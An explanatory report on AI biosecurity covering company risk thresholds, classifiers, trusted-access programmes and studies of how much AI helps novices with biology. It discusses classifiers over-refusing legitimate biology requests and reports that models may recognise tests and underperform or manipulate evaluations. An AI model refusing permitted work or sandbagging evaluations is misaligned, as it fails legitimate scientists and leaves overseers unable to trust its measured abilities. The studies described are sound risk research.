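Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 precautions in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model had not needed them, but that the company had begun preparing because later models might. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed them, and described the decision to apply them as erring on the side of caution.

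The new deployment measures applied only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate AI models, called classifiers, monitored users' questions and Claude's answers and blocked a narrow class of dangerous content. Anthropic wanted to prevent long chains of help with these weapons, and accepted that users might still obtain single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held them. The limit works because a large model's weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out. A laboratory cannot protect a virus this way, because a tiny sample may be enough to grow more.

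OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the system as "High" for biological and chemical risk, its first launch in that category, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Biosafety has a precedent for this kind of caution. A laboratory may handle an unidentified sample at a higher biosafety level until it knows what the sample is, which it can usually find out. But more than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still wrote in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 that it "treats" the model as able to help with existing kinds of weapons, which leaves open whether the model can.

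Some of Anthropic's supporters were unhappy that it had changed its rules before they took effect. In 2023 the company promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped the promise in March 2025 because dangerous abilities do not fall into clear levels, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for changing its commitments. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken anything, since it had never determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. Anthropic had already dropped the promise by then.

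### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and judged the levels a partial success (Anthropic, 2026), because they had led its staff to build better safeguards and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the company had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, and in biology it often could not tell. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.

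This "zone of ambiguity" undermined the policy's political purpose. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, but ambiguous results were weak evidence that they should. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the policy's highest levels alone. RAND, for example, considers it "currently not possible" to protect model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

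The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first category still includes at least ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological weapons. The promise to pause is much narrower, because Anthropic now commits to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It says it may also pause in other situations.

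Anthropic no longer lists in advance the controls required for future abilities, and instead wants a developer to make a strong argument that the risk is low. Biosafety had already moved in the same direction. The World Health Organization replaced the fixed levels in its laboratory biosafety manual with a risk assessment for each piece of work in the 2020 edition, so that laboratories could choose precautions that suited the work and their resources. Anthropic's policy is therefore closer to current international biosafety practice than it was when the company copied the American levels.

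An approach based on arguments needs someone who can reject bad ones. In biology, an institutional committee or a national regulator can do this. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty and would prefer that outside bodies judge the arguments of all leading developers, but for now it mostly judges its own.

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models. OpenAI's High and Critical levels resemble them.

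| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could make with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Existing kinds of weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | New weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |
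| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or automated equipment working without people | Highly dangerous new threats or, with automated equipment, known ones too |

All these thresholds need a baseline, because they measure help beyond what people could get anyway. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic explained in its first policy that a company should leave its rivals' latest models out of the comparison, because otherwise every company could claim that its own model added little to an existing danger.

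Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, saying the new version better matched the threat. The following month, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The new wording may well be an improvement, but it is harder for outsiders to hold a company to a threshold that changes weeks before a close decision than to fixed levels.

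The meaning of "catastrophic" has also changed. In 2023 Anthropic used it to mean events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 2026 policy gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

### Information hazards

Sealed suits and airlocks cannot contain research results once they are published. Bostrom gave this problem a general name in his 2011 paper "Information Hazards". Detailed data, general ideas and attention to a topic can all be hazardous. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how simple they were to make.

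Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett, Anders Sandberg, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Gigi Gronvall applied the idea to biotechnology in 2019. They argued that biology's security rules were poorly suited to hazardous information because the rules had developed around materials. They advised scientists to consider the hazard before starting a project, to ask how much the result would help defenders as well as attackers, and to disclose the result in whatever way most favours defenders. For example, a scientist might tell a vaccine developer about a finding without publishing it.

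A dispute over influenza research had already shown how hard it is to withhold the details of risky research. By 2011, a Dutch team and an American team had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. That December, a US government advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details of the methods. Supporters of publication replied that other scientists needed the results to recognise dangerous strains in nature. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full, partly because nobody had a practical way to give the details only to people who needed them. The board reversed its position in March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared that year.

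A careful team may also achieve little by withholding a dangerous finding if others can make the same discovery. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that 20 groups could each publish a finding that would do more harm than good, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. With five groups it would be 23%, and with 100 over 99%. The group that most underestimates the danger makes the decision for everyone, even if every group is careful and well-meaning.

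The usual remedy is for each group to defer, at least partly, to the judgement of the others. If the same 20 groups followed a majority vote, the chance of publishing by mistake would fall below one in a billion. But this assumes that they make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely for people who share training, donors and arguments. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would be 5% with or without a vote. Letting any one group veto publication would make it too easy to block beneficial findings. If each group had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to such a finding, at least one would block it 64% of the time.

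AI developers turned these ideas into staged release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text, but held back the full version because people might use it for spam or fake news. It released increasingly larger versions, then the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already built and released their own copy in August, so holding back the full version delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months.

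Companies now often let a small group try a model before opening it to everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical version in which a developer starts with a few closely monitored users and admits more as its controls prove effective. A company that keeps the model's weights can still withdraw the model, so this kind of release is easier to reverse than scientific publication. However, a model is harder to review before release than a biology paper, because no committee can read everything the model might write.

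Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a claim. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it thought scientists' use of Claude could support biological weapons development. It withheld the institutions, countries and specific techniques, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, but shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. Withholding the techniques was sensible, but without them an independent virologist cannot judge whether the research was as worrying as Anthropic believed. OpenAI similarly plans to share high-level findings about biology only where they do not create information hazards.

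Even public evidence can be hard to check. MCNAIR, which reviewed the published case for keeping Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on labor-intensive tests. Few outsiders would have the resources to repeat them.

Companies also keep things secret for reasons other than safety. Anthropic may cut passages from its public risk reports to protect the public, intellectual property or privacy, or to comply with the law. A reader who finds a gap cannot tell which reason applies. Since a revision in July 2026, the company has required itself to disclose in general terms when it has removed something. The revision also reduced access inside Anthropic. At least 200 employees must now have access to the complete report, instead of everyone with regular clearance.

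Outside reviewers who can read the complete text are a good compromise, because they can check the evidence without spreading it. Anthropic's policy provides for them in some circumstances. The company selects the reviewers, subject to approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the value of their review depends largely on whether it picks people willing to disagree with it.

### Checking the customer

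Synthetic DNA suppliers that screen orders check the buyer as well as the sequence. AI companies have adopted a version of these buyer checks. The Frontier Model Forum listed identity checks for users as an experimental safeguard, alongside DNA order screening. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set up trusted-access programmes, which vet users who want advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*.

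These programmes matter more as the standard restrictions grow. In 2025 Anthropic said its classifiers blocked a narrow class of information. By September 2026 it said newer models such as Claude Fable 5 restricted "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries". The Irish Times reports that Fable passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. A biologist without special permission may therefore pay for the best model but have most of these requests answered by the older one.

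OpenAI's biodefence programme for GPT-Rosalind is open to academic, non-profit, government-affiliated and small or medium-sized teams that aim for a clear public benefit. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI covers the cost of access. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the vaccine initiative CEPI, and SecureDNA, which uses the model for DNA screening. OpenAI looks at an institution's expertise and governance, monitors use where appropriate, and can later narrow or withdraw access. It does not allow dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible.

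Screening is easier for a DNA supplier than for an AI company. The supplier receives a specific sequence, which software can compare with known dangerous ones, and ships the product to an address. An AI company might receive the same question about how a virus evades the immune system, worded the same way, from a student, a vaccine designer or an attacker. It can sometimes learn more by following a user's questions over several weeks, but this requires much closer surveillance than checking an order.

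When the filters wrongly flag a harmless question, a legitimate biologist may have to reword it, settle for an older model or apply for permission, while a physicist gets an answer immediately. Anthropic acknowledged when it introduced the classifiers that they might occasionally affect legitimate queries, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that filters may have a high rate of false positives and that identity checks can shut out legitimate users.

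The published figures do little to show how serious the problem is. Anthropic researchers reported in early 2025 that a version of the classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If, hypothetically, one request in 100 concerned biology and all the extra refusals fell on those requests, the classifiers would refuse another 38% of biology requests despite the small overall increase. A refusal rate for professional biologists would be far more informative, and companies with vetted users could measure one.

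Anthropic's five cases show a limit of vetting. The company banned the accounts, but the users were working scientists, and it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. One exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning bird flu research. Safeguards kept this researcher from using the more capable models, and Anthropic thought the weaker ones had given only limited help. In another case, Claude blocked a request for help with a grant application that described the researchers as civilians, although Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute.

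Such cases may not be rare. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. Many of these scientists might have passed a check that they worked at a real laboratory. An identity check is good at excluding impostors, but it cannot settle a disagreement about whether a real scientist's project is too dangerous.

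The companies' main response to complaints is to exempt trusted users from some of the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that AI companies could "piggyback" on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous material. That should work well for a large drug company with a compliance department, but a good biologist at a small university may have no comparable protocols to show. Scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models have no approved way to get access, however harmless their work. Some of the users in the September report had evaded these regional blocks, and Anthropic counted the evasion among the warning signs.

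### What biosecurity has taken from AI

Traditional oversight of biology starts with lists of organisms and types of experiment. AI safety researchers instead test what a system can do, including things its makers never planned. Biosecurity groups such as SecureBio have adopted this approach. It has also influenced ideas about which biological data should be public.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose classifying pathogen data by the abilities it would give an AI model trained on it. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is one of the lead authors. The lowest of the five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The middle levels cover data from which a model could learn general patterns in viruses and, higher up, how viruses behave in animals and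 people. The highest, BDL-4, covers data on altered viruses more dangerous than those found in nature. The name is modeled on the biosafety levels (BSL), but Bloomfield and colleagues say there is no other connection, so data from a BSL-3 laboratory need not be BDL-3.

A standard method in machine learning is to leave out part of the training data and see what the model can no longer do. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and its performance on them improved. Leaving data out of a model therefore gives limited protection if anyone can download the data and add it back, so Bloomfield and the co-authors want to control the data itself.

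At the higher levels, data would stay inside secure computing systems. Approved researchers would send their programs to the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use systems like this for patient records, though not for training large AI models. More than 100 researchers at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting endorsed data controls in general.

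The proposal would weaken the open sharing that has helped biology progress, so Bloomfield and colleagues limit it to a small amount of newly created data and would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a major outbreak. They acknowledge that its main scientific weakness is the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to gain the most worrying abilities. Some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, and if those predictions keep improving, restricting the measurements will achieve much less.

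### Is biology a good model for AI risk?

David Manheim, who has worked on both subjects, argued in 2024 that the differences between biological risk and AI risk matter more than the similarities. He asked only whether one risk is a good guide to the other, and set aside the danger that AI might help someone make a pathogen.

He first compared what pathogens and AI could attack. Pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly, have evolved defences and are heavily researched. AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, markets and politics as well as through biology, and nobody understands all of these well enough to defend them. This is a good reason not to expect an AI disaster to look like a pandemic. It is a weaker objection to safety levels, which control a hazard at its source and can work without a complete list of targets. Anthropic's current thresholds, for example, also cover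 sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

Manheim next argued that the world has well-developed means of dealing with disease and very few for AI. He put health spending at tens of trillions of dollars a year and AI safety funding at tens of millions at best. Both figures now look wrong, because global health spending is closer to $10 trillion and AI safety philanthropy had reached hundreds of millions by 2024. The gap is still enormous, but it reflects spending on ordinary healthcare much more than on preparation for engineered pandemics. The treaty against biological weapons, which Manheim also counts as an advantage for biology, has no system for verifying that states comply.

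His argument about standards is stronger. Doctors and laboratories know which diseases they must report and to whom, and scientists have a personal reason to follow safety rules because they could be the first to fall ill. When he wrote, AI developers had no comparable duty to report incidents and no agreed body to receive the reports. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and California's law also requires them to report serious safety incidents. The difference in personal incentives remains, because a programmer who skips a safety test is in no more danger than anyone else.

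Manheim thought the comparison between AI and biology could still be useful for analysis, and that similar methods might work in both fields if people kept the differences in mind. His defenders and critics could probably agree that the comparison works best for misuse, where AI companies, like DNA suppliers and laboratory directors, have to let many people do useful work while stopping a few from doing harm.

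The comparison is weakest for misalignment, because a virus can mutate but cannot recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests meant to assess them. Laboratory biosafety has no procedure for that, so researchers who worry about misaligned systems have borrowed more from computer security, where people routinely plan for opponents who adapt.

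## Measuring whether AI helps people make biological weapons

It takes both fields to measure uplift, the help AI gives an attacker beyond what a search engine and a library would provide. AI researchers can run the models and switch off the safeguards, but most need biologists to tell a useful answer from a convincing mistake and to judge whether a laboratory plan would work. Few biologists, in turn, know how to get the best out of an AI model. The two groups have studied uplift together since 2023, with mixed results. AI models outscore virologists on written questions and make novices several times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit.

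### How the two fields divide the work

In a typical study, biologists write the tasks, decide what counts as success and judge the results. AI researchers choose the models, record how people use them, and look for the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability. They also decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on, to learn what an ordinary customer could get from it, or off, to learn what someone could get by stealing the model or removing its safeguards.

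Testers also have to account for models that detect when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that this has become more common, so a model might do worse on a test than it would for an attacker.

Researchers have used four kinds of study, and each leaves something out.

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question tests | Whether a model can answer questions that experts find hard | Whether a novice would ask the right question or could act on the answer |
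| Computer-based tasks, with and without AI | Whether AI improves a person's answers, designs or code | Physical work, and mistakes that appear only in a laboratory |
| Randomised laboratory trials | Whether AI makes people more likely to complete physical tasks | Obtaining a laboratory and materials, and any model released after the trial |
| Expert forecasts | How much specialists think a result should change estimates of the overall risk | Direct evidence, since a forecast is a judgement |

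### Early studies and the Virology Capabilities Test

An early attempt was a classroom exercise at MIT in 2023. Three groups of three or four students with no scientific training asked chatbots to help them plan a biological attack, and within an hour the chatbots had suggested dangerous pathogens and ways to obtain them. Kevin Esvelt of SecureBio and his co-authors concluded that language models would make such pathogens widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. But Peppin and colleagues point out that the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show that the chatbots added anything to what the students could have found online.

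Two studies in 2024 made that comparison. RAND had 45 people write attack plans, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in the plans' scores. OpenAI gave a similar exercise to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found that GPT-4 improved their results mildly at most, and not by a statistically significant amount.

Meanwhile, the written tests became much harder. SecureBio researchers and their colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A question with six statements has 64 possible answers, so guessing rarely works.

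Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, using the internet but not AI. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists. Chan and colleagues still used the 43.8% figure in September 2026, but o3 was several generations old by then, so the best current models would probably score higher.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The study's 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biological experiments.

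Ten of the 57 participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. Over two months they answered questions from six tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, either with AI or without, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could consult several leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4.

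AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so participants with AI were right about three and a half times as often. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, and Chan and colleagues repeat the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in each group. A person who is right 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which corresponds to being right 18% of the time, close to the accuracy measured with AI.

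On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also outscored experts on a test about human pathogens (41% to 31%), but scored lower on one about molecular biology (25% to 33%). Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time, which may partly explain the novices' lead.

AI made no clear difference on one of the longer tasks, a virology design problem. Participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone received a published paper that described the key method, so they had to interpret the method but not find it. This suggests that AI helps less when someone already has the right document. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

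The models usually scored higher alone than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49%, almost twice as much as novices with AI. Some participants evidently failed to get the models' best answers or got them and did not trust them, and those who deferred more to AI tended to score higher.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that safeguards hardly hinder novices, because 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some participants who did not mention an obstacle may not have met one, and an exam question about virology looks much less suspicious than a request for help with an attack. The researchers add that a plausible but wrong answer may deter a determined user better than a refusal. That would be a serious problem for legitimate virologists, who would get false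 advice about dangerous work if they asked the same question.

The uplift on computer-based tasks is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But its exact size is uncertain, because only ten people supplied the results for six of the eight tests.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. Earlier trials with physical laboratory work had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

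The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

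Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They included measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers used only low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so participants never carried out the whole process. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

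The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people without AI completed them (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial was much too small. If AI had really raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result.

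Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference by the trial's tests. Those tests were one-sided, which made them easier to pass, and the trial did not adjust for testing several tasks, so this result alone would not be convincing. But people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

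After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. Their estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32, so the trial gives no reason to expect the gains to multiply across tasks. If they did, a 1.42-fold improvement at each of three independent tasks would make someone almost three times as likely to complete all three.

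### Why high test scores and a null result can both be true

An expert who writes a test question has already noticed a problem, picked out the relevant facts and described them in the right terms. A novice in a laboratory has to do all this before a model can help. Someone who cannot tell that their cells look unhealthy will not ask what is wrong, and may not recognise a bad answer to the questions they do ask.

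Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone else. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The models also often made mistakes in analysing sequences and choosing materials, two tasks participants needed help with to assemble DNA. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but chose the right ones about as often. This part of the null result therefore came from the models' weakness at digital work, which newer models may do better.

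Many participants used AI in a limited way. About 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, although pictures might have helped with problems they could not describe. But the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the others, so more frequent use would not necessarily have changed the result.

Statistical uncertainty could also explain some of the difference between the studies. At the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval, novices with AI were correct about 2.4 times as often as those without it, which is just below the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62. The two studies measured different things, but their results do not flatly contradict each other.

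The trial is a poor guide to the worst case. Its models date from mid-2025, and nobody has yet published a comparable trial with newer ones. Participants had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home, while a determined attacker could take much longer. But participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a ready supply of materials to order from, which made their work easier than an attacker's would be.

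Both large studies tested novices, who may not be the people AI helps most. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on who gets the most help, since a typical American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources. Chan and colleagues expect someone with basic university training in biology to gain more than a novice, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They expect states to gain relatively little, but even a small improvement could matter if a state already has specialists and advanced laboratories.

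AI companies have tested some of these groups themselves, but their trials were often very small. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found in trials that Claude notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons, and this contributed to its decision to use stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials of this kind typically had about 8 to 10 participants.

### What forecasters made of the evidence

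Even a perfect laboratory trial would not show how likely an attack is, because that also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get materials, and whether someone stops them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 existential risk tournament, has tried to estimate the overall risk by surveying specialists and superforecasters.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The best model had already outscored most individual virologists on this test by then, so part of this condition may have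 been close to true.

The institute then worked with Active Site on a second survey, in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the result of the laboratory trial (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median prediction for the three core tasks | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
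|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists' predictions were the furthest from the result, but the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the techniques were to learn. Their error is a reason not to rely only on specialists to judge what novices can do.

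The trial changed most forecasters' views only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. An outbreak counted as large if it caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and human causes included laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

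Forecasters also considered repeats of the trial with newer models. They expected a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would slightly more than double their estimate of the risk, presumably because attackers face other obstacles and some outbreaks have nothing to do with AI.

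In the first survey, experts thought strong AI abilities would make an epidemic five times as likely, raising the risk to 1.5%. In the second, forecasters put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the first survey's estimate without those abilities, even though the virology results had been public for months. The surveys had different participants and definitions, so the results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a good reason not to treat the 1.5% as a prediction.

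### The tacit-knowledge objection

Long before ChatGPT, some scholars of biological weapons doubted that lack of information was the main obstacle to making them. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past state and terrorist programmes and found that skills were hard to pass from one group to another. Soviet specialists took years to make an existing production process work at a new plant, even though they had the documents and some of the experienced staff. Secrecy made the problem worse by separating people who needed to learn from each other.

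Kathleen Vogel reached a similar conclusion in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She interviewed scientists behind well-known virus experiments and found that their published methods left out much of the skill they had needed. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel are right, a chatbot mostly gives attackers information they could already get.

News coverage often ignored this possibility. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) collected headlines from *Foreign Policy*, *Vox* and the *New York Times* suggesting that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within anyone's reach. Later that year, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research and found that it did not support the popular concern. They wanted researchers to study every stage of an attack and pay more attention to models built for biology. They also advised governments not to require tests that lacked a sound scientific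 basis.

This was a fair summary of the evidence in 2024, but the studies available then were small and could have missed a moderate effect. Part of the review is also out of date, because results on computer-based tasks now clearly show that AI helps novices more than the internet does on many written questions. Some of the reviewers also had a commercial interest. Several worked for Cohere and one for Mistral AI, which both develop language models and have released the weights of some of them.

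The laboratory trial gives the tacit-knowledge argument mixed support. Very few people completed the core sequence, even with good equipment and unlimited attempts, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel would probably have predicted. But more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which biologists usually regard as a skill learned from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that such tasks are too hard for novices. Assembling DNA, where planning and analysis matter more, was one of the tasks that held many people back.

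Other critics think AI could get around the need for practical skill. The analysis that Chan and colleagues cite against the tacit-knowledge argument also reports that leading models can accurately guide someone through a demanding virology procedure. This is worrying, but it does not show that a novice could follow the guidance. Automation could matter more in the long run. In three laboratory experiments, a robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model and assembled DNA correctly, and another AI-driven robot grew cells about as well as people do. Such robots could replace some manual skill, but only for people with access to them.

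### The charge of circular evidence

In 2023 *Propaganda or Science*, a post on LessWrong, accused researchers of presenting advocacy as science. It examined every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a GovAI paper about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Propaganda or Science* argued that anyone who wants to restrict these models because of biological risk should show that the models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of this information is what stops attackers.

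According to the post, none of the citations met that standard. Some led to statements from Anthropic, which had not published the data behind them. Most of the others ultimately depended on the MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group. Almost all of the papers the post criticises had funding from Open Philanthropy, and the post accuses the funder of supporting research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

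The charge against Open Philanthropy worried some effective altruists. In the discussion of *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, one participant argued that the charge mattered more than the quality of any single paper, because Open Philanthropy would not deserve the movement's support if it had either failed to supervise its grantees or deliberately paid for propaganda.

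Several people who replied to *Propaganda or Science* accepted that the evidence was poor but rejected the post's explanation. One had worked for 18 months at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy and could remember only one project the funder had suggested. Others noted that Open Philanthropy also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher wrote the paper the post cites to show that information is not the main obstacle. A SecureBio employee said that biosecurity researchers had partly relied on information they considered too dangerous to publish. The post's author replied that people who argue for new laws based on secret information have to be especially careful with the reasoning they do publish.

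Later studies suggest that funded research does not always give the same answer. RAND had received Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI and biosecurity, and published a null result in January 2024. The laboratory trial received money from Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies. A biosecurity donor might have preferred an alarming result, and the companies a reassuring one. Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but neither had authority over its design. Hong and colleagues also registered the trial's main measure in advance, which made it hard to switch to a more convenient one later.

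These studies also come closer to meeting the post's standard. Zhang and colleagues showed that AI gives novices better answers than the internet alone does, at least on difficult biology questions. Hong and colleagues tested whether this kind of help removes a practical obstacle and found at most weak evidence that it does.

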